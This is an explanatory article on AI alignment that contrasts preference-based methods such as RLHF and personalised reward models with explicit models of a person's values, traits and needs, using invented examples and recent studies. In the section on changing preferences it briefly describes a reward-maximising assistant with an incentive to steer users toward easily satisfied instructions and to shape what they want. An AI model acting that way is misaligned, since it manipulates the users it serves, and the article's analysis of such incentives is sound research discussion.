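# Aligning AI with individual people: models of values, traits and needs compared with preferences

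## Preferences, values, traits and needs

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, or as would be good for them. Most methods rely on preferences. People compare a system's answers or click on items while using a product, and developers train the system to produce more of what people chose. In a smaller body of research, the AI is given an explicit description of what one person considers important, what she is like and what she needs, and uses it when answering her or making recommendations.

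Preferences, values, traits and needs are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. An ordinary evening is enough to show the difference. Dana, an invented student, opens a video feed at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at one. In the morning she is tired, regrets the two hours and says she would rather have slept.

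### Five ways to describe the evening

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, without a reason for the ranking. "Dana prefers sleep to videos" is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes subjective rankings like Dana's from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, so that economists would not have to guess at states of mind. Most economists did not go that far, but they continued to infer preferences from choices. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they have ever picked X when Y was also an option. Dana could have stopped after each video but kept watching for two hours,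 so the inference is that she ranks more video above sleep. *Compass* (2026) describes social media feeds as inferring what users want in the same way, from clicks, watch time and likes.

Suppose Dana then deletes the app at breakfast. She has now picked each option over the other, so the simple rule ranks them as equal, which describes regret poorly. An economist can remove the contradiction by treating scrolling at midnight and scrolling at breakfast as different options. But this leaves two rankings and no indication of which one a helpful feed should follow.

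A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, for example by picking the better of two AI answers. Dana's is for sleep. Economists and survey researchers both work with such reports, and can treat hers as one more piece of behaviour or as testimony from the only person with access to her mind. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 whose behaviour, like Dana's, differed from their stated preferences. They said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard scores as unreliable. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. The researchers wanted to hear how people explain the gap,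 so they dropped four respondents who did not show one. The study therefore cannot show how common the gap is.

A value is something a person considers important across many situations and uses as a reason for choosing, such as honesty or security. Psychologists, most famously Shalom Schwartz, measure values with questionnaires. Some philosophers define them more narrowly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take from Charles Taylor the definition "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quietness criterion expresses something she cherishes. If Dana values doing her coursework well, that explains why she minds the lost night, and it is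 also relevant to many choices that don't involve a feed.

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Personality psychologists study traits and typically sort them into the Big Five. If Dana is impulsive, knowing this would help a designer predict what she will do tomorrow night, but not judge whether she should do it. The designer could use it to protect her or to keep her engaged for longer.

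A need is something a person must have to live or do well, whether or not they want it at the moment. Dana needed sleep at midnight, even though she did not want it. The concept comes from theories of need, most famously Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, and also appears in philosophical accounts of well-being. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists physical health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth among the components these accounts usually include. A person can have a need without showing it in anything they do or say. This makes needs attractive as a guide but also dangerous, because someone other than Dana may end up declaring what she needs.

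Alignment researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on "value alignment" and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures need some discounting, because the team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works closely tied to training on human feedback, which tilts the sample towards preferences. Annotators also agreed only moderately, with pairs giving the same answer 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values and a low chance-corrected score of 0.22. Even with these limits, the review shows that researchers use the terms loosely. "Value" can also confuse readers because in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, it means a numerical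 estimate of future reward, not a human value such as honesty or security.

### How preference-based alignment works

Preference-based alignment means training or steering an AI to satisfy preferences, usually through a learned score called a reward. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which answer won and train a reward model on those results. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Third, the original model generates answers, the reward model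 scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The link between scores and choices is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The probability that a person picks A is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With rewards of 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself; it acquires meaning only next to the reward of some other answer.

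Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. If people chose A in 73 of every 100 comparisons, a score difference of about 1 fits best.

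That 73% could come from one person wavering between two good answers, or from 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who just as firmly prefer B. A reward model that pools everybody's comparisons, with no information about who made them, ends up with the same difference of 1 in both cases. The formula doesn't require pooling, and developers can fit a reward to one person's choices if they have enough of them.

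The formula is a special case of a more general rule, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of human choice in the field. The rule multiplies the rewards by a number β, which represents how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the better option. With the same rewards of 2 and 1, she takes it 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 88% at β = 2. The rule treats departures from the best choice as noise, but Dana's are not noise, since they all go in the same direction, night after night. The same rule puts the reward for another video above the reward for sleep when fitted to her watch history, and below it when fitted to her answers the next morning.

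This approach became standard because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good poem or a tactful reply, and telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than producing the better one. People can also compare answers without having a theory of the good life. Lambert credits RLHF with making the success of ChatGPT possible. RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that a program can check, while they use preferences mainly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

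### The target and the evidence

Dana's evening could raise two different complaints. The first is about the evidence, meaning whatever developers observe to find out what the AI should do. Her clicks may be bad evidence of what she prefers. The second is about the target, meaning what the AI should serve in the end. Her preferences may be the wrong target, however well somebody measures them.

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences (what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts), her interest or well-being, and values, meaning what an individual or society thinks the AI morally ought to do. He uses "values" in a more moral sense than psychologists do. Revealed preferences have practical advantages, since the data are readily available and an AI can respond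 to them in real time. But people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had little may have learned not to want more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting her values.

None of this counts against rewards in general. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode any of Gabriel's six targets, depending on how developers learn it. An argument against rewarding clicks is therefore not by itself an argument against using preferences, let alone against reward learning.

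*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a theoretical model, with no data from real users, to show how badly a platform can go wrong because of bad evidence alone. The platform aims to improve the user's welfare but observes only her behaviour. The user has a reflective side, which benefits from each video until it has had enough, and an impulsive side, which sometimes makes her watch the next video before she has thought about stopping.

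As an invented example, suppose that after each video there is a 90% chance that Dana's reflective side would still gain from another. Without impulse, she would stop after an average of 10 videos, all worthwhile. If each video also has a 90% chance of triggering the impulse to keep watching, she watches another 9 on average, for a total of 19. A second user who has no such impulse but wants to watch more videos could also average 19 and enjoy every one. The platform would record the same average session length for both users.

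Next the platform makes its videos more gripping, and the chance of triggering the impulse rises to 95%. Dana now drifts through 19 extra videos, and her average session grows from 19 videos to 29. Suppose each worthwhile video gives her 2.5 units of benefit and every video takes time worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. A visit that used to leave her 6 units better off (25 minus 19) now leaves her 4 units worse off (25 minus 29), and if she foresees this, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this pattern in general form, with engagement climbing steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". They add that for other kinds of content, higher engagement does make users happier. A platform cannot tell from session length which kind it has.

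A defender of preferences can accept all of this and look for better evidence of what Dana prefers, either by asking Dana or by using a model of choice that allows for impulse. Aligning AI with informed preferences goes a step further, because developers then correct the preferences they observe. Gabriel points out that they must then decide what counts as a correction, and they cannot settle that by observation alone.

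### What an individual value model would be

An individual value model is an explicit description of one person's values, traits or needs that an AI can consult and the person can inspect. Dana's might record that she cares about her coursework and a few close friends, gets absorbed easily late in the evening, and does badly on less than seven hours of sleep. A short description in ordinary language, like this one, is called a value profile. An individual value model could also be a set of questionnaire scores. A reward model fitted to Dana's choices would also contain information about her, but as millions of numerical parameters that produce a score. She could not read it, and if it was wrong about her, she could correct it only by making more choices.

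A value written as plain text can be too vague to guide an AI. "Dana cares about her friends" doesn't settle whether a feed should show her a friend's post at half past midnight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to plain-text values. If a student asks an AI that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, it might hand them over, refuse, or explain the concepts, and any of these could be called helpful. The paper argues for more structured representations that record why a value matters and how it relates to others. It acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

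Whether an individual value model is worth building depends partly on whether it makes a better target than preferences do. Dana's evening is weaker evidence for values than it seems, because her stated preference already favoured sleep. A value model has to improve on preferences in harder cases, where she has never formed a preference about the choice at hand or has one that she would disown after some thought. It also has to avoid paternalism, which becomes a risk as soon as anyone but Dana decides which of her wishes count.

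The other question is whether anyone can measure such a model accurately and get an AI to use it. The natural test is to have an AI predict a person's answers or choices from the description. Its accuracy can then be compared with that of a guess based only on her age, sex, education and politics, and with how consistently she repeats her own answers when asked again later. This is a fair test of measurement, but it is less useful than it might appear for deciding what to align the AI with. A description that predicted Dana's behaviour without error would predict two more hours of scrolling tomorrow night, and the reason for consulting her values was that they might support a different choice.

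## The argument against taking preferences as the target

Predicting Dana's choices more accurately does not settle what a feed should do for her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, November 2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that an AI should use preferences as evidence of what people value while aiming at something else. They call the view they oppose "preferentism".

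### Four theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferentism as four theses. The first is that people more or less act to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The second is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is, and that designers should build and analyse AI by the same standard. The third is that an AI is aligned with one person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. The fourth is that an AI serving many people should add their preferences together and satisfy the combined preferences.

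Researchers can accept some of these theses and reject others. For example, someone who thinks Dana is bad at getting what she wants, and hopes an AI will do better on her behalf, rejects the first thesis and accepts the third. The third matters most for aligning an AI with one person, and much of the case against the first two also counts against it.

It is hard to know how many researchers hold the theses, because few write them down. A 2026 review of 94 alignment papers by Smart and colleagues found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. It also found that 87% use utility maximisation and only 9% base values on principles. The 87% is weaker evidence of support for the theses than it seems, because reward learning maximises a score by construction and the sample leans towards reward learning. Smart and colleagues call the figure unsurprising. Their finding that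 53% of the papers treat values as static is of little use, since pairs of annotators agreed on that question only about half the time.

The team goes on to argue that anyone who adopts this framework must believe that human values are individual, static and reducible to one scale. That doesn't follow, since an engineer with no view about what is in people's heads can still fit a reward to their choices because it works. In one of the works from which the team built its sample, OpenAI researchers wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with broader human values.

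### A ranking without its reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it leaves out what makes the better option better. Suppose Dana reads two comments on an essay draft and prefers the first, which is short and blunt. She may have liked its honesty, or she may have been in a hurry. If she has to choose next week between a long honest comment and a short flattering one, the recorded preference is consistent with either choice. An AI needs information about her reasons to extend her preferences to new options in a way she would endorse.

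Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. Dana, choosing a summer job, first evaluates each offer separately for pay, for what she would learn and for how much she would see her friends. Then she weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some offers unranked. Finally, she picks an offer. Her preference forms only at the second stage, from the evaluations she made in the first. This is what they mean by saying that people construct preferences from reasons and values. They don't claim that people go through all three stages before every choice. People often choose out of habit, though they can still explain a habit by what they value.

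A defender of reward learning could reasonably reply that honesty, brevity and the other values can be inputs to the reward function, and that training can find how much each one counts for Dana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues like much of this reply, but object that a value such as helpfulness can't be observed directly in an answer, since judging it means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the answer got her closer to doing it. This shows that the inputs are hard to compute, but not that a large enough reward model couldn't compute them. Their second, more serious objection is that the reply assumes Dana can always trade her values off against each other.

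### Choice, welfare and commitment

The complaint that a single preference ranking leaves out too much is older than AI alignment. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made it against economists who assumed that people pursue their own interest in every choice. Economists can make that assumption true by definition, by defining a person's preferences by her choices and assigning higher utility to whatever she picks. Anyone who chooses consistently then counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is a "single-minded egoist" or a "raving altruist".

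It is circular to define preferences by behaviour and then use them to explain that behaviour. Sen grants that the theory is not quite empty, since inconsistent choices would refute it. But people like variety and their tastes change, so when someone picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, an observer can seldom tell whether she was inconsistent.

Sen also distinguishes two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment, in passages that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, quotes at length. In an invented example, two people each give 50 euros to a campaign against torture. The first feels sick when he reads about torture and feels better after giving. His motive is what Sen calls sympathy, because other people's suffering directly affects his own welfare. The second doesn't feel worse when she reads about torture, but she thinks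 it is wrong and wants to help stop it. Her motive is what Sen calls commitment. When people act from commitment, what they choose can differ from what is best for their own welfare. The second donor knew that giving would leave her 50 euros poorer and no happier.

An AI that sees only the donations cannot tell these two people apart. It could improve the first donor's welfare by hiding news about torture from him, but this would do nothing for what the second donor cares about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds the same weakness in RLHF, which treats a rating the same whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

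Sen concludes that one ordering cannot represent a person's choices, welfare and moral judgments at once, and he mocks the "rational fool" of economic theory, who uses "one all-purpose preference ordering". He adds that researchers cannot establish the role of commitment by watching choices alone and will also need introspection and discussion. This is an early argument for asking people about their values, but it is an argument against revealed preferences in particular, because the second donor could state her preference if somebody asked her. Sen also leaves open how often commitment matters in practice.

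### A choice that no single number represents

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose this person, Nadia, has thought about the choice for months and prefers neither option. This doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, any improvement to one would make her prefer it, yet she could still be undecided after the employer abroad offers another 1,000 euros a year. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

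No utility function can represent her position. Write u for utility. Nadia certainly prefers the better-paid job abroad to the original one, so

u(better-paid job) > u(original job)

She prefers neither job to staying, nor staying to either job. The only way to express that with single numbers is to make them equal:

u(stay) = u(original job) and u(stay) = u(better-paid job)

The two jobs therefore have equal utility, which contradicts the first line. Nadia has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, a pair of options that she neither ranks nor regards as equal.

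A reward model fitted to Nadia's choices would hide the gap. Suppose an app makes her choose between each pair of options equally often, and she picks at random whenever she has no preference. She always takes the better-paid job over the original, and she chooses staying half the time when it is paired with either job. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards place the original job about 0.76 below staying and the better-paid job about 0.76 above it. The model therefore predicts that she would choose the better-paid job over staying 68% of the time, but she chooses it 50% of the time. An assistant that maximised this reward would advise her to give up her political freedom for 1,000 euros a year.

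Two numbers per option work better. Staying might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, the original job 1 and 8, and the better-paid job 1 and 8.1. Nadia then counts as preferring one option to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. She now prefers the better-paid job to the original, and the scores correctly leave staying unranked against either job. An assistant using these scores therefore has no recommendation to give her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome this, since they want an assistant to tell people when a choice is hard.

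Someone who believes in utility functions might say that Nadia has a ranking but hasn't thought long enough to discover it, and the example cannot rule this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people seem to have incomplete preferences, but it is difficult to show that no amount of further thought would complete them.

Another objection is that preferential gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose Nadia holds the better-paid offer. She agrees to swap it for staying, and then to swap staying for the original offer, because in each case she doesn't prefer either option. The two swaps have cost her 1,000 euros a year, though she had no objection to either. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen propose a solution, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt. Nadia can refuse any option that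 is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid offer, she then declines the original one, so she can have a preferential gap without being exploited.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade off price against quality when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, and that a single score works well enough there. Models of individual values can also have this problem. A model that weights freedom at 0.6 and security at 0.4 and adds up the weighted scores is still a utility function. Smart and colleagues raise a similar concern about Schwartz's theory of values, which they classify as ultimately committed to a single scale because it settles conflicts by ranking values by importance. The assistant helps Nadia because it keeps her values separate, which a model can fail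 to do even if it names them all.

### Preferences that change

People's preferences also drift over time, and they change when people learn new facts, think things over or get used to what is available. People sometimes change them on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. Preferences vary with context too. The people who rate AI answers usually judge how well an answer follows an instruction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little reason to expect such judgments to carry over to what would be good for a user over months and in different parts of her life.

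Changes in preferences are a bigger problem when the AI causes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through their interaction with AI, and that a system which aims only to satisfy expressed preferences may succeed by shaping what people want. Suppose Dana enjoys 6 of every 10 documentaries her feed offers. The feed switches to short clips, and after a month she enjoys 9 of every 10. Her measured satisfaction has risen from 60% to 90%, but the figure would be the same whether she had discovered a new pleasure or lost the patience for documentaries.

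Giving the AI a different reward for each context does not solve this. An assistant that is rewarded for satisfying its user's current instruction, and that maximizes its total reward over time, has an incentive to persuade the user to give instructions that are easy to satisfy.

Values also change, however, so a value profile can go out of date too. Schwartz holds that an adult's basic values stay fairly fixed, while Smart and colleagues point to psychological and ethnographic work that describes them as much more fluid. If values do change more slowly than preferences, a value model will stay accurate for longer. But an AI can also influence a person's values, and knowing that they change slowly doesn't help anyone decide which influences are acceptable.

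### Three replies in defence of preferences

Someone defending preferences as the target can say that the AI should satisfy the preferences Dana would have if she knew more and had thought longer. Gabriel lists these informed or idealised preferences among his possible targets. In the easiest cases, this approach needs no theory of values. If Dana opens a forty-minute video because she thinks it lasts three minutes, an AI can correct the mistake without changing anything else about her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution for cases like this, where a person is learning about the world or her own tastes.

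Reflection is harder to model than missing information. To predict what Dana would want after a good night's sleep and an hour's thought, an AI has to know what she would think about, including her coursework, her friends and how much each matters to her. It therefore has to model her values, even if the target is still called a preference. The AI must also tell her mistakes from her wants, which nobody can do from her choices without assumptions about how she errs. Some changes in preference also don't reflect better knowledge. If Dana takes up religion at thirty, neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed, so an AI instructed to follow her informed preferences has no basis for choosing between them.

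Some versions of the reply openly rely on values. The workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences and appeals to what people want from AI on reflection, which it takes to be accuracy over flattery and honesty over validation. Honesty is a value by any definition, but it is the same value for every user, so the paper offers no support for modelling each user separately. A stricter defender could let Dana herself choose the conditions, for instance that only what she wants when rested should count. This avoids importing anyone else's values and seems to be the best form of the reply, but it works only if Dana has a view about which of her moods to trust.

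Such a view is itself a preference about preferences. Sen proposed something similar, a ranking of whole preference rankings. The commentary on his essay gives the example of a person who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". She prefers lamb to vegetables, but she would rather have a ranking that puts vegetables first, and she may order the vegetables for that reason. Dana's regret has the same structure, and we can describe it without adding a new kind of psychological entity.

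The higher ranking has no automatic authority, though. Someone who loves dancing may wish she didn't because her family taught her to be ashamed of it, and an assistant that helped her to stop would be acting against her interests. Sen saw a similar problem in the work of the economist John Harsanyi, who gave each person one ethical and one subjective ordering but no way to choose when the two conflict. A ranking of rankings, like a simple ranking, also leaves out reasons. The reluctant lamb-eater might be concerned about animals, her cholesterol or what her partner thinks. Whether she would wish to avoid lamb grown in a laboratory depends on which of these it is, and her ranking of rankings doesn't settle the question because it covered only lamb and vegetables. The assistant can ask her again whenever there is a new option. To ask less often, it has to find out why she has these wishes,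 which is a question about her values.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the broadest reply. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), a person's preferences cover everything she cares about, including other people and the distant future. Preferences in this sense rank entire futures. The second donor prefers futures with less torture, and Dana prefers futures in which she does her coursework well. Russell treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, not as their definition, so Sen's charge of circularity doesn't apply to his view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell among researchers who aim AI at self-regarding preferences, but that description fits his usage poorly.

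If "preference" includes everything Dana cares about, it includes her values by definition, and the disagreement over the target becomes partly a disagreement over words. Part of it remains, because Nadia still cannot rank her two futures, and Dana at thirty may rank hers differently from Dana at twenty. A complete list of comparisons between futures would also be impossibly long and, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, would give almost no guidance in a situation that isn't on it. Any usable version has to be compressed into something shorter, and what a person values is an obvious candidate. A person's preferences in Russell's broad sense deserve respect, but that is no reason to think that the data developers actually collect, such as her clicks or her choice between two chatbot answers, capture them.

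### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role, not a model of each user's values, and nothing in the argument so far shows that an AI should follow such a model. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already does something like this under a misleading name. The people who rate answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, so their ratings are evidence about a shared standard and reveal little about what any of them would personally enjoy.

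Adding up preferences and negotiating norms can lead to different decisions when other people have a stake. In an example from the paper, developers ask users whether they would enjoy an AI that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers favours building it, but a norm negotiated by the affected parties might give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a common scale for ranking every outcome, and they would let everyone concerned negotiate what the norms should be.

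That leaves much undecided. Where people don't agree on norms, the authors suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree to, which is an idealisation much like the informed preferences the authors find insufficient. The ideal of a helpful assistant is also vague, and the objection that Edelman and colleagues raise against plain-text values, using the example of a student and a take-home exam, applies to it equally.

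Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant, among other things, understands and respects the values of the person it serves, which can take priority over her immediate requests. At one point they go further, writing that ambitious forms of alignment must learn how each person constructs her preferences and follow the values behind them. But when they discuss how to build such an assistant, they treat learning about the user and learning how to assist her as separate tasks. The norms of the assistant's role would determine how it may use a model of Dana's values.

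A role norm for Dana's feed might be to ask every user after half an hour whether they want to continue. That rule requires no knowledge of Dana or access to her private life, and it might prevent most of her lost sleep. A value model would be justified only if it did better, for example by recognising the night before an exam, when she would most want to be asked.

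## Learning one person's preferences from their choices

One alternative to building a value model of Dana is to ask everyone after half an hour whether they want to continue. Another is to fit a reward model to Dana's own choices. If the reward model predicted her preferences well enough, an AI could serve her without any description of what she values, and the model wouldn't average her preferences with other people's.

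### Why one shared reward fails

Suppose Dana always picks the shorter of two chatbot answers, while another user, Omar, always picks the more detailed one. In their pooled comparisons, each kind of answer wins half the time, so the best-fitting reward model gives both kinds the same reward and predicts either user's choices no better than a coin toss. If nine more users share Omar's taste, detailed answers win 10 of every 11 comparisons. Their reward is then 2.3 higher than that of short answers, and a chatbot that maximises this reward always gives Dana a detailed answer.

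Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use the same conflict in tastes to introduce their method. They also simulated a robot in a maze, with users who wanted it to go to different places. After training on one shared reward, the robot headed for a goal that satisfied none of them.

The simplest remedy is a separate reward model for each person, but one person rarely supplies enough comparisons. PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers in 2023, contains about 19.5 comparisons per person. *EXACT* (2026) reports that reward models trained separately for each PRISM user predicted 50% to 59% of choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

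### A hidden vector for each user

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, addresses this shortage by learning from many users how people tend to differ. A new user's choices then only have to show where she falls within that variation.

Dana first marks the answer she prefers in a few pairs (two to eight in the experiments with language models). An encoder network turns these choices into a vector, z, a list of numbers, and estimates how uncertain each number is. The reward model then takes z as an extra input whenever it scores an answer for her. The choice rule is still Bradley-Terry, with r(A, z) in place of r(A).

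As a toy example, suppose Omar and Dana share a reward function, which multiplies an answer's level of detail by a single number z. The level of detail is 2 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and z is 1 for Omar and −1 for Dana. The short answer's reward is then 0 for both of them. The long answer's reward is 2 for Omar, so the model predicts that he picks it 88% of the time. For Dana it is −2, and the prediction falls to 12%.

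Nobody tells the encoder that detail matters. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together so that a vector computed from some of a user's choices predicts that user's other choices. The quantity to maximise is

(average log probability of the other choices) − β × (distance of z's distribution from a standard bell curve)

The second term makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual users, and β sets the term's strength. After training, a new user answers a few questions and gets a vector without retraining.

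The uncertainty estimates help choose those questions. Asking Dana to compare two answers that everyone ranks alike reveals nothing about her, so the method looks for the pairs where her choice would narrow down z the most. In the simulated robot tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so Dana's rewards could also come out many times larger than Omar's, which would disrupt the training of one system for both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data.

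### From simulated users to real ones

The 2024 experiments used simulated users and two models that are now very old, GPT-2 and Llama 2. In the main language test, one user always chose the answer that GPT-4 had scored as more helpful, and the other chose the one it had scored as more honest. With GPT-2, a shared reward correctly predicted 49.8% of choices, and variational preference learning predicted 74.8%. With Llama 2, the figures were 47.2% and 76.4%, from a single run. With four simulated users, the difference was smaller, at 53.5% and 61.5%. Variational preference learning was still more accurate when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder.

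These results show that the method can separate users who differ sharply, but not how much real users would gain, because the team removed every pair on which all the simulated users agreed. With those pairs gone, a shared reward was almost certain to do no better than chance in the two-user test.

The encoder can also fail without anyone noticing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training sometimes gives every user practically the same vector. The reward model can often predict choices fairly well from the prompt and the answers alone, and a vector that never varies reduces the penalty term to zero. The model then has a single reward shared by all users. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B with four types of simulated user, the shared reward scored 57.4% and variational preference learning scored 57.1%.

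Their remedy is to invent an opposite for each user by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. Dana's opposite would choose much as Omar does. Training then pushes the encoder to place the two on opposite sides of zero, which it can't do if it gives everyone the same vector. Accuracy rose to 62.2%. With only two types of user the gain over a shared reward was about one point, from 62.6% to 63.7%. (These numbers are not comparable with those from 2024, since the shared reward starts from a much higher level here.)

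Another recent design makes the individual part of the model smaller still. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give all users the same set of base reward functions and each user only a set of weights:

Dana's reward = w₁ × (base reward 1) + w₂ × (base reward 2) + …

Training aims to find starting weights that can be adjusted to suit Dana using only a few of her comparisons, and it emphasizes users who are hard to predict. This reportedly beats earlier methods consistently. The formula resembles a list of values weighted by importance, but the learned base rewards have no names, so Dana could not check whether honesty is among them, as she could in a value profile.

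It is hard to say how good the best personalised reward models now are. A shared reward is already a strong baseline on real people's choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that it scores about 63% on PRISM and 67% to 71% on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The separate models in *EXACT* scored lower than this baseline on PRISM, but the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ.

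*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them, and the reward model had to pick the answer that covered them. Among models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, variational preference learning chose correctly more often than a shared reward model on lifestyle questions (67% to 58%) and on society and culture (67% to 61%), but did one percentage point worse on arts and entertainment.

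Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, without any information about the user. This may be partly because the answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred answers at least 4.89 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones no more than 4.55. Gemini was also judging its own writing. The benchmark has only one question per user, which gives methods that learn from a person's earlier choices little data.

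### A blind test with 530 people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, accepted an invitation to try chatbots trained on their own earlier ratings. Each typed an opening message, picked a favourite among the answers from four unlabelled chatbots, then continued talking to all four.

The first chatbot was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the same model trained on everybody's pooled PRISM preferences, and the third also had a learned vector for each participant. The second and third used a training method that adjusts the language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions, based either on demographic facts alone or on those facts plus a summary of the person's stated preferences and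 past ratings.

The personalised chatbot received 31.8% of first choices, the pooled one 28.5%, the unmodified one 22.0% and the one with a written description 17.7%. Chance would give each 25%. After the full conversations, participants rated the personalised chatbot 5.8 points out of 100 above the unmodified one. Pooled training without any personal vector accounted for 4.3 of those points. The remaining gap in ratings between the personalised and pooled chatbots was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked them first was not.

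A good part of the trained chatbots' advantage came from writing longer replies. Their opening replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified chatbot, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of winning by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled chatbot's lead more than the personalised one's, which is the best sign in the study that the vectors captured something specific to each person.

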